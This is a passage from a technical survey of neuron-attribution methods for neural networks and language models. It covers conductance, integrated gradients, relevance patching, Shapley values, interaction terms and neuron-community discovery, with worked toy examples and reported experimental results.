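Dhamdhere and colleagues extend this to hidden neurons. A pixel affects the output through all the neurons in a layer, and the chain rule splits ∂F/∂xᵢ into one term for each of them. Conductance keeps the term for neuron j and sums it over all the pixels:

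Condⱼ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

The terms for all neurons in a layer sum to ∂F/∂xᵢ, so the neurons' conductances sum to F(x) − F(x′), the full change in the output. This adding-up property holds only if everything the output depends on passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP layer, so the neurons in one MLP layer account for only part of the change.

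Integration also helps with saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is twice its input, up to a maximum of 1. At an input of 1, the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. Conductance includes the part of the path where the output was still rising, so it assigns the full 1 to the hidden unit.

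Suppose all five activations in the example network rise together from 0 to 1 as the input moves from the baseline to the studied input. In the first half of the path, c + d is below 1, so c and d each have a gradient of 3, while a and b each have a gradient of 0. In the second half, a + b is above 1, so a and b each have a gradient of 2, while c and d each have a gradient of 0. The score of each of these four neurons is its nonzero gradient times 1/2, the fraction of the path where that gradient applies.

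| Score | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change × gradient at the all-on input | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Change × gradient at the all-off input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient integrated from all-off to all-on | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |

The integrated scores add up to 5, the full change in y. The OR accounts for 3 points and the AND for 2, each split equally between two neurons. But the scores don't predict the effect of removing one neuron. Removing c alone leaves y unchanged, although c scores 1.5, and removing a alone lowers y by 2, although a scores 1.

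### How conductance compares with ablation

When Dhamdhere and colleagues compared activations with the effects of ablation, they also evaluated three other scores and a second network. The image network had 5,484 filters in the layers they studied, and they tested the ten with the highest conductance on each of the 100 photographs. The second network had 256 filters and classified text as positive or negative.

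They also tested how well each score picks out filters that identify a class. They chose four groups of five image labels, selected a few filters for each group, and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. The last two columns show the classifier's average accuracy on new images.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text | Accuracy, 5 filters | Accuracy, 20 filters |
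|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Activation times gradient matched the ablations best. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient. Their objection is a reason to prefer conductance only if influence means a share of the whole output. For measuring the effect of removing a single neuron, activation times gradient is more accurate and takes less compute. Conductance did better in the classifier test, but that test measures what the filters encode rather than their influence.

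The sign problem also explains the negative correlation for internal influence in the text network. Many of the numbers that represent words there are negative, and the score omits them.

Removing filters in order of conductance changed the image network's answer after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 photographs. The text network's answers depended on more filters. Across about 4,000 sentences, nearly every filter pushed only towards a positive judgement or only towards a negative one. A few filters had high conductance for phrases such as "not bad", and most of the other sentences that gave them high conductance also contained a negation.

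### A cheaper way to compute conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the image test to 100 photographs because conductance was slow to compute. Their formula contains ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, a separate derivative for each pair of neuron and pixel. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that these derivatives are unnecessary.

The proof takes three steps. First, the input moves in a straight line, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ equals dxᵢ/dα, the speed at which pixel i changes. Second, the sum over pixels can move inside the integral, where it becomes Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα). Third, by the chain rule, that sum is dhⱼ/dα, the speed at which the neuron's own activation changes. This leaves

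Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

which is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer instead of the pixels. To compute it, one divides the path into n steps, multiplies the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation since the last step, and adds up the products. Each step takes one ordinary run and one backward pass, which together serve every neuron in the layer.

Although the pixels change along a straight line, the activations usually follow a curve, and its shape affects the scores. Suppose the input to the example network changes so that a turns on first, followed by b, c and d. Neuron a gets 0 because it has no effect alone, and b gets 2 for completing the AND. Neuron c gets 3 for making the OR true, and d gets 0 because the OR is already true. The scores 0, 2, 3, 0, 0 still add up to 5, but a and d now tie with e. Averaging each neuron's score over every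 possible order gives its Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit that comes from game theory.

Integration doesn't always improve on a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues took a network that classifies handwritten digits and reset the 10% of its neurons whose values differed most from those on a black image. They compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores.

| Score | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time |
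|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 seconds |
| Difference from baseline × gradient | 457 | 255 | 14 seconds |
| DeepLIFT | 422 | 146 | 15 seconds |

DeepLIFT, an earlier method, passes differences from the baseline back through the network by fixed rules. It was the most accurate of the three and nearly the fastest, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Elsewhere, Shrikumar and colleagues also warn that saturation can make a single gradient unreliable.

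Research on language models mostly uses simpler versions of conductance. One version averages the gradient along the path and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. *Matryoshka Attribution* found that this version agrees closely with true conductance on a set of language-model tasks, and that the number of steps mattered more than the choice between the two. Going from 5 steps to 10 raised the average faithfulness of the selected components, taken over sets of different sizes, from 0.82 to 1.30. Going to 30 brought no further gain.

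### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of these scores in language models is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), in which Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that store individual facts, such as the capital of a country. They scored each neuron by tracking the probability of the correct answer as the neuron's activation rises from a reference value to its actual value. They then suppressed or amplified the top-scoring neurons to check that they affected the answer. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring method as conductance adapted to the MLP layers of a transformer.

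*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that such neurons track word patterns more than facts. Neither the score nor the suppression test can rule this out. Suppose a neuron makes "Dublin" more likely whenever "Ireland" and "capital" appear close together. It will get a high score on "The capital of Ireland is", and suppressing it will make "Dublin" less likely, whether or not the model uses it to represent a fact. Telling the two possibilities apart requires prompts that rephrase the fact, as well as prompts that use the same words for something else.

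Onami and colleagues similarly object that researchers in studies of this kind often don't check whether the neurons they find also matter for other tasks. They checked this on seven language models and seven tasks, covering law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and translation. They scored each unit by its activation times the gradient of the probability of the right answer, then set the top 0.5% of units to zero. In most cases the models' task scores fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B dropped from 80% to under 1%, but only to 75% when they zeroed the same number of random units.

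Many of these units were not specific to one task. In both Qwen3 models, removing the units chosen for one task ruined performance on nearly all the others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each task's list had roughly 5,570 units, and 2,055 of them were on all seven lists. When Onami and colleagues kept the shared units in place and removed only the rest of a task's list, only that task was harmed. The units that score high on one task therefore include both specialised and general-purpose ones, and telling them apart requires comparing tasks.

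Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% on a two-choice common-sense test, where guessing would give 50%, and 39% after random units were removed. The test probably also measured whether the model gave its answer in the expected form.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a quantity called relevance, instead of the gradient, backwards through the network. It starts with the output number and divides it among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. Those units' shares are divided among their own inputs in the same way, and so on back through the layers. The rules are designed to keep the total relevance the same in every layer.

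RelP (relevance patching) uses this idea to improve attribution patching. It keeps the difference between the two activations but multiplies it by a relevance coefficient instead of the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed the method independently. To apply it, one runs the model normally, then computes ordinary gradients while treating certain numbers as constants.

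| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its size | hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU, which turns z into z·σ(z), with σ(z) between 0 and 1 | hold σ(z) constant |
| Attention, which takes a weighted sum of vectors | hold the weights constant |
| Product of two computed numbers | halve the gradient |

SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, shows why holding numbers constant can help. Its minimum is about −0.28, near z = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of that output to the input. RelP holds σ(z) constant at about 0.22 and multiplies it by −1.28, which attributes the whole −0.28 to the input.

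The halving prevents double counting. If u = 3 and v = 4, their product is 12. The gradient is 4 with respect to u and 3 with respect to v, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 for each, or 24 in total. Halving the gradients gives 6 for each, which adds up to the correct total of 12. Products like this occur in the MLP layers of most recent language models, where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Without the halving, the score would double each time a path passed through such a layer. Arora and colleagues prove that, with these rules, the scores from a single backward pass add up to the output, without any integration.

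Their proof covers networks without constant terms, but the example network has them. Holding each ReLU in its current state turns y into 2(a + b − 1) + 3, so RelP gives 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, the same as activation times gradient. These scores add up to 4, and the constants −2 and +3 supply the remaining 1 of y. RelP therefore describes how the network produced this output, but it gives no credit to c and d for keeping the second unit at zero.

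On the prompts about one person giving something to another, RelP's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models of up to 7 billion parameters and report that RelP consistently did better than attribution patching. The gains were large for MLP outputs and the residual stream but smaller for attention.

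### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons at each token position. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, in four types of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows a subject such as "The parents". In the others, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the subject belongs to a clause inside the sentence.

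In one test of RelP, researchers took 300 pairs of prompts for each type of sentence. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers ranked the neurons by their average RelP score over the pairs. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons chosen by integrated gradients did worse at most set sizes, even though integrated gradients used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

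The choice of units mattered even more than the choice of score. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies of "neurons" had used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output vector. With integrated gradients as the score in both cases, switching to the activations inside the layer made the selected sets about 100 times smaller for the same performance. They found a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

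They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each activation separately and so makes single neurons more likely to develop distinct roles. Each output coordinate, by contrast, mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. The scores fit this account. Some activations had very large scores and most had small ones, so a short list captured much of the total effect. The top activations were also spread over many layers, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

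Many of the selected neurons had recognisable roles. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the word "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was plural. One of them, in layer 17, responded to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in the final layers and responded to the form of the upcoming verb.

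The 200 neurons account for the difference between a singular and a plural subject in short sentences built from templates. This doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough for the model to write a grammatical sentence, because the attention layers kept working normally and every ablated neuron kept its average value, which preserved whatever the prompts had in common. The result also held when Arora and colleagues calculated the scores without the second prompt of each pair, using zero as the baseline. This matters for ordinary text, which doesn't come in matched pairs. The researchers also used RelP to score the links between neurons.

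### Where a single backward pass falls short

RelP's advantage over integrated gradients doesn't extend to every kind of unit. *Matryoshka Attribution* compared the two on whole attention heads and MLP layers in four language models. On the faithfulness-based measure described above, RelP averaged 0.72, while integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 1.30. AttnLRP, a related method that also passes relevance through the attention weights, scored 1.32. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it misses components that work by changing where the model attends, which may explain part of the gap.

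For scoring single neurons, one gradient is a reasonable substitute for integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement but a poor one on arithmetic. *Matryoshka Attribution* measured how often small sets of neurons preserved the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where random sets scored about 0.02. On agreement, activation times gradient, which uses a single gradient, scored 0.62 and integrated gradients scored 0.68. On four kinds of arithmetic, such as adding hours or months, the scores were 0.34 and 0.52.

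*Matryoshka Attribution* mainly proposes learning the ranking instead of calculating it from a formula. The method gives every neuron an adjustable score, starting at zero. At each step, it picks a random number k, mostly keeps the values of the k highest-scoring neurons, and moves the others towards their values on a second input. It then adjusts all the scores in the direction that best preserves the original answer. After one step of the simplest version, the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients, shifted so that they average zero. With further training, the scores also reflect which other neurons are present.

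On average over the agreement and arithmetic tasks, the learned ranking was slightly worse than integrated gradients at finding small sets, scoring 0.56 against 0.60. Choosing small values of k more often during training raised the learned ranking's score to 0.62. On the faithfulness-based measure, the learned ranking scored 6.2 and integrated gradients 1.5. A value far above 1 means the selected neurons favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. A ranking can achieve this by putting neurons that oppose the right answer at the bottom, even though the model normally uses them.

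## Sharing credit among neurons that work together

Single ablation measures each neuron's effect only with all the others in place, so in the example network it overstates the joint effect of a and b and misses that of c and d. The Shapley value measures a neuron's effect with every possible set of the others in place and averages the results. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of people earn together.

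### The Shapley value of a neuron

As before, m(S) is the target quantity when only the neurons in the set S keep their activations and the others sit at baseline. For n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_S [m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages the effect of adding i over all sets of each size, then averages the results across sizes.

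Equivalently, suppose we set all neurons to baseline, restore them one at a time in a random order, and credit each neuron with the change in the target when we restore it. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. In the example with all five neurons on, restoring a adds 2 to y if b is already restored, which happens in half of the orders, and otherwise adds nothing. So a and b each get 1. Restoring c adds 3 if d is not yet restored and otherwise adds nothing, so c and d each get 1.5. Neuron e gets 0.

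Integrated gradients gave the same numbers, but the two methods don't always agree. If the output is ReLU(2a + b − 1) and both neurons are on, the Shapley values are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, while the integrated gradients are about 1.33 and 0.67.

The Shapley value is the only score with all four of these properties:

| Property | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | the values sum to m(all) − m(none) | 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 5 |
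| Zero contribution | a neuron that changes nothing in any set gets 0 | e gets 0 |
| Symmetry | neurons that are interchangeable in every set get equal values | a equals b, and c equals d |
| Additivity | if the target is a sum of two quantities, each value is the sum of the values for those quantities | the AND and the OR can be scored separately |

Additivity also means that a neuron's value for a whole dataset is the average of its values for the separate inputs.

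Like the integrated scores, Shapley values don't predict the effect of removing a single neuron. They also depend on the target. If the target is the answer, with yes as 1 and no as 0, c gets credit only when it returns after a and b but before d, which happens in one of every twelve orders. The values become 5/12 for a and b, 1/12 for c and d, and 0 for e, which reverses the ranking.

### Neuron Shapley

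In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the rule to image networks. They counted each filter as one neuron and used its average output over a set of images as the baseline. The method needs no gradients, so the target could be any measure of performance, such as accuracy on one class. For Inception-v3, an image-recognition network with 17,216 filters, they estimated the values in three steps because the number of possible sets of filters has more than 5,000 digits.

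**Sampling orders.** They drew a random order, removed the filters from the intact network one at a time in that order, and recorded how far accuracy fell at each step. Removing filters in one order gives the same credits as restoring them in the reverse order. Each order gives one measurement per filter, and a filter's average over many orders approaches its Shapley value.

**Stopping early.** Removing about 10% of the filters in random order breaks Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou stopped once accuracy fell below 20% and gave the remaining filters zero credit for that order. This saved about 90% of the computation and lost little, since at most 20 percentage points remained to be shared among more than 15,000 filters.

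But a threshold that is too high can change the ranking. Suppose we stop removing neurons in the example as soon as y falls below 4. Removing either a or b lowers y to 3, so we stop there, usually before both c and d are gone. The estimates become 0.83 each for a and b and 0.25 each for c and d, which reverses the ranking of the two pairs.

**Sampling near the cut-off.** Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 filters, not to know every value exactly. They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample next. After each order, they calculated a confidence interval for every filter's value. They then took further samples only for filters whose interval still contained the 100th-largest estimate, and stopped when there were none left. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that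 plain sampling needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

Even with these savings, Inception-v3 took 3,000 orders and 21 hours on 100 machines. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines.

### What the values found in image networks

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When Ghorbani and Zou chose filters by conductance instead, they had to remove twice as many to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

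That comparison somewhat favours the Shapley values, because they were calculated directly from accuracy on batches drawn from 25,000 images, while the conductance scores came from 100 images. But Shapley values also did better when both methods used the same 25 images of carousels. Removing 20 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced accuracy on carousels to 8%, compared with 40% when the filters were chosen by conductance.

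Filters with negative values make performance worse, so removing them can repair a network without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou took a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from photographs of celebrities and tested it on a more varied set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and its average accuracy overall from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy on the varied set only to 88.7%.

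They also looked for filters that made Inception-v3 vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it. Here, the target was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the top 16 filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. This is a weak defence, as Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge, because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack. But attacks designed on other networks became 37% less successful on average.

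Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used the same algorithm to help an image classifier, again a modest one with 18 layers, learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. After each task, they froze the filters with the highest values and let the others keep learning. This gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than the next-best method that stores no old examples. The gain was 2.88% or 6.46%, depending on whether the classifier was told which task an image belonged to.

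### Larger units in language models

Sampling takes much more computation in a language model. A single random order of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 459,000 runs without early stopping. Researchers have therefore mostly applied Shapley values to larger parts of language models.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in each of 32 layers. They tested the model on arithmetic, recognising languages and naming capital cities. One expert in an early layer was important for all three tasks. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16%, from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer did little harm.

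They then ranked the experts by their values for simple arithmetic and tested the effect of removing them on school mathematics problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, roughly as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Like the critical units found by ablation, an expert with a high value may be one that nearly every task needs.

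Other studies use the name "Shapley" for different degrees of approximation. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) samples orders of attention heads and stops measuring a head once it is clear whether its contribution is positive or negative. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores whole transformer layers and uses a sliding window to reduce computation. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts from records of which ones the router chose together, without removing any of them. It calls these scores "Shapley-style", and they aren't meant to be exact Shapley values.

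### Two networks with the same values

Even exact Shapley values don't show how neurons combine. Suppose we swap the two gates in the example, so that a and b form an OR worth 2, while c and d form an AND worth 3:

y′ = 2·(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)) + 3·ReLU(c + d − 1)

The threshold is still 4, so the network now computes (a OR b) AND (c AND d). With all five neurons on, the scores for the two networks are:

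| Score for a, b, c, d, e | Original network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one neuron from the full set | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 |
| Gain from adding one neuron to the empty set | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0 |

The two networks have the same Shapley values but different rules. If c is off and the other neurons are on, the original network outputs yes and the swapped one outputs no. In these networks, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and addition scores, which hides the difference between those scores.

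More inputs easily separate this particular pair. If all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common, the average Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25, 1.125, 1.125 and 0 in the original network, and 0.75, 0.75, 0.375, 0.375 and 0 in the swapped one. An OR is true on three quarters of the inputs and an AND on one quarter, so averaging gives more credit to the neurons in the OR. Using the yes/no answer as the target also separates the networks, even on the single input.

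But a ranking can't identify the rule in general, whatever the choice of inputs or target. Four neurons that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. A rule assigns yes or no to each setting, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules (Boolean functions), but only 75 ways to rank four neurons, counting ties. With any scoring method, at least 874 rules must therefore have the same ranking.

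"At least three neurons are on" and "an odd number of neurons are on" are very different rules, but both treat all four neurons alike. If all settings are equally common, any score that respects symmetry gives all four neurons equal scores under either rule. The same is true of all 32 rules that depend only on how many neurons are on.

The scores contain more information than their order, but not enough to describe the target for every subset of neurons. Four neurons have 16 subsets, so a full description takes 16 numbers, and a list of scores provides only four. For n neurons, a full description takes 2ⁿ numbers, and the list provides n.

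### Interaction terms

Interaction terms supply what the separate scores leave out. For two neurons i and j, the interaction is

I(i, j) = m({i, j}) − m({i}) − m({j}) + m(none)

It is positive if the two neurons contribute more together than the sum of what each adds alone, and negative if they contribute less. For a set R of any size, the general formula is

I(R) = Σ_T (−1)^(|R| − |T|) · m(T)

where T runs over every subset of R, including the empty set and R itself. For a single neuron, this is just the gain from adding it to the empty set.

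| Set of neurons | Term in the original network | Term in the swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| {a} and {b} | 0 each | 2 each |
| {a, b} | +2 | −2 |
| {c} and {d} | 3 each | 0 each |
| {c, d} | −3 | +3 |
| Every other set | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is positive for the AND because neither neuron has any effect alone, and negative for the OR because either neuron alone produces the full effect and adding the second changes nothing. The sign therefore distinguishes the two networks on the input where their Shapley values are equal. Together, the terms describe the target completely, since m(S) is the sum of the terms for every subset of S.

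The interaction terms also explain why the Shapley values agree, since the Shapley value divides each term equally among the neurons in its set. Neuron a gets 0 + 2/2 = 1 in the original network and 2 − 2/2 = 1 in the swapped one. Neuron c gets 3 − 3/2 = 1.5 in the original and 0 + 3/2 = 1.5 in the swapped one.

Ghorbani and Zou rely on the same division to prove that no other score has the four properties. If a target equals 1 when every neuron in R is present and 0 otherwise, neurons outside R must get no credit, and those inside R are interchangeable, so each must get 1/|R|. Every target is a weighted sum of targets like this one, with the interaction terms as the weights, so additivity determines all the values.

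Interactions are hard to calculate because each subset of neurons has its own term. Five neurons have 32 subsets, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. Researchers can work with interactions in large models only if most interactions are negligible or if they limit themselves to pairs of neurons.

There is some evidence that a few interactions dominate. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports this for interactions among the words of a prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this pattern. It runs a model many times with a different random set of parts removed each time, trains decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the large interactions from the trees.

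They applied this to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history. When they removed heads from groups of three layers, the model stayed more accurate if they accounted for interactions when choosing the heads than if they scored each head separately. Interactions within a layer were stronger in deeper layers. The search works best when a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same parts. It does worse on a function such as "exactly one of a and b is on", where neither neuron has an average effect of its own.

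Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, used only pairs. They scored each pair of experts based on the size of the outputs the two produce when the router selects both, then removed the set of experts with the smallest total of single and pair scores. In three models of up to 122 billion parameters, they compared this with four methods that score experts separately. When they removed half the experts, their method had an average rank of 1.58 out of five, compared with 2.42 for the next best. Its advantage was smaller when they removed fewer experts.

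However, their pair scores are never negative. The scores can therefore represent cases where losing two experts together does more damage than losing each separately would suggest, as with c and d, but not cases where it does less, as with a and b.

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions between individual MLP neurons in three language models fine-tuned to rank search results. They report that removing the groups of neurons they found did 3 to 5 times as much damage on unfamiliar data as removing groups found by ordinary clustering. It isn't clear that interactions explain this. They measured the model's output immediately after the layer, as a weighted sum of its activations plus whatever bypassed the layer. In a weighted sum, one neuron's contribution doesn't depend on the others, so the interactions should be zero. Their other method pairs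 neurons whose activations are correlated, but such neurons may not affect each other's influence.

### Groups of neurons that recur together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found groups of neurons by starting from many separate rankings. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and scored its MLP neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, a score they chose over seven alternatives. They took the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

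Shilov and colleagues then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists. Some neurons appear so often that they coincide with almost everything, so the strength of a link depended on how far the number of joint appearances exceeded what chance would predict. They used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of strongly linked neurons, repeated this at six levels of detail, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

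Appearing together doesn't prove that neurons work together, so they tested the groups by zero ablation on new prompts. They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. A group passed on a prompt if three conditions held in the same set of layers:

- Removing the group changed the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
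- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also changed it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in those layers preserved it, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes, after "an", words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, produced a median divergence of 0.053.

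Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in those layers off, except for the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept from the "an" group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
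| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons destroys the behaviour, but removing any one of them does almost no damage, so single ablation would rank all six near the bottom. The neuron in layer 14 contributes the most on its own, but the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". It resembles the OR in the example network, except that the neurons contribute unequally and some combinations work better than others.

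A group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text behaves very differently. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group changed the model's next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing one particular neuron from the group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is necessary even when the other six are present, like a or b in the example. We therefore can't tell whether a neuron is replaceable just from knowing that it belongs to a group.

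### How much the groups explain

At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. To find out how much of this could be chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping group sizes the same. In a separate experiment built from one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.9%.

A prompt counts as "explained" if a group accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, even if the rest of the model's computation remains unexplained. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a single group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. The attention layers work normally throughout.

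Many of the groups do fairly simple things. Shilov and colleagues asked a language model to sort 5,281 groups by function. It classified 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% as retrieving information or calculating. They warn that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad.

More than 10.3% of predictions may depend on small groups of neurons, because the search covers only the last token position and so misses neurons that work together across several positions. Each round of grouping also assigns a neuron to only one group, although the neuron may take part in several behaviours.

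The initial scores can miss neurons too. In the example network, activation times gradient is zero for c and d on every input, because their gradients are nonzero only when both neurons are off, and then their activations are zero. A search that starts from this score would never link c with d, even though removing both changes the answer.

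## Scores based on activation and on what a neuron encodes

Ablation, gradients and Shapley values measure a change in some target quantity. Scores that take less compute use only the neurons' activations, sometimes with the size of their weights or with labels for the inputs. These scores show which neurons are active or what they encode, but researchers often treat them as measures of influence.

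### Activation and weight size

The simplest of these scores is mean activation, the average size of a neuron's activation over a set of inputs. But a very active neuron may write only a short vector, so other scores also use the weights. Yu and Ananiadou's comparison includes one such score, activation size times vector length, |mᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖.

Another is based on Wanda, a method for deleting weights from language models. Wanda scores a weight by its absolute value times the typical size of the input it multiplies. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, score a whole unit by adding up these products over its incoming weights:

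scoreᵢ = Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| · RMS(xⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i, and RMS(xⱼ), the root mean square, is the typical size of that input.

All five neurons in the example network have an activation of 1 on the studied input, so activation alone can't rank them. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weights gives 1 for a, b, c and d and 0 for e, which correctly rules out e. The Wanda score would still give e a positive score because it uses incoming weights.

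Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) argue in *From Heads to Neurons* that ranking neurons by activation produces many false positives in models that process both images and text. A very active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, make the right answer less likely, or write information that later attention layers discard. Their alternative, HONES, first finds the attention heads that matter most for a task, then measures how much each neuron's direct contribution to the right answer falls when one of those heads is disrupted.

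They removed the top 1% of MLP neurons under each score and measured the relative drop in accuracy on questions about photographs.

| Score used to choose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of activation | 3.2% | −2.4% |
| How often the neuron is active | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's gain | 16.5% | 19.4% |
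| QRNCA, a gradient-based score | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

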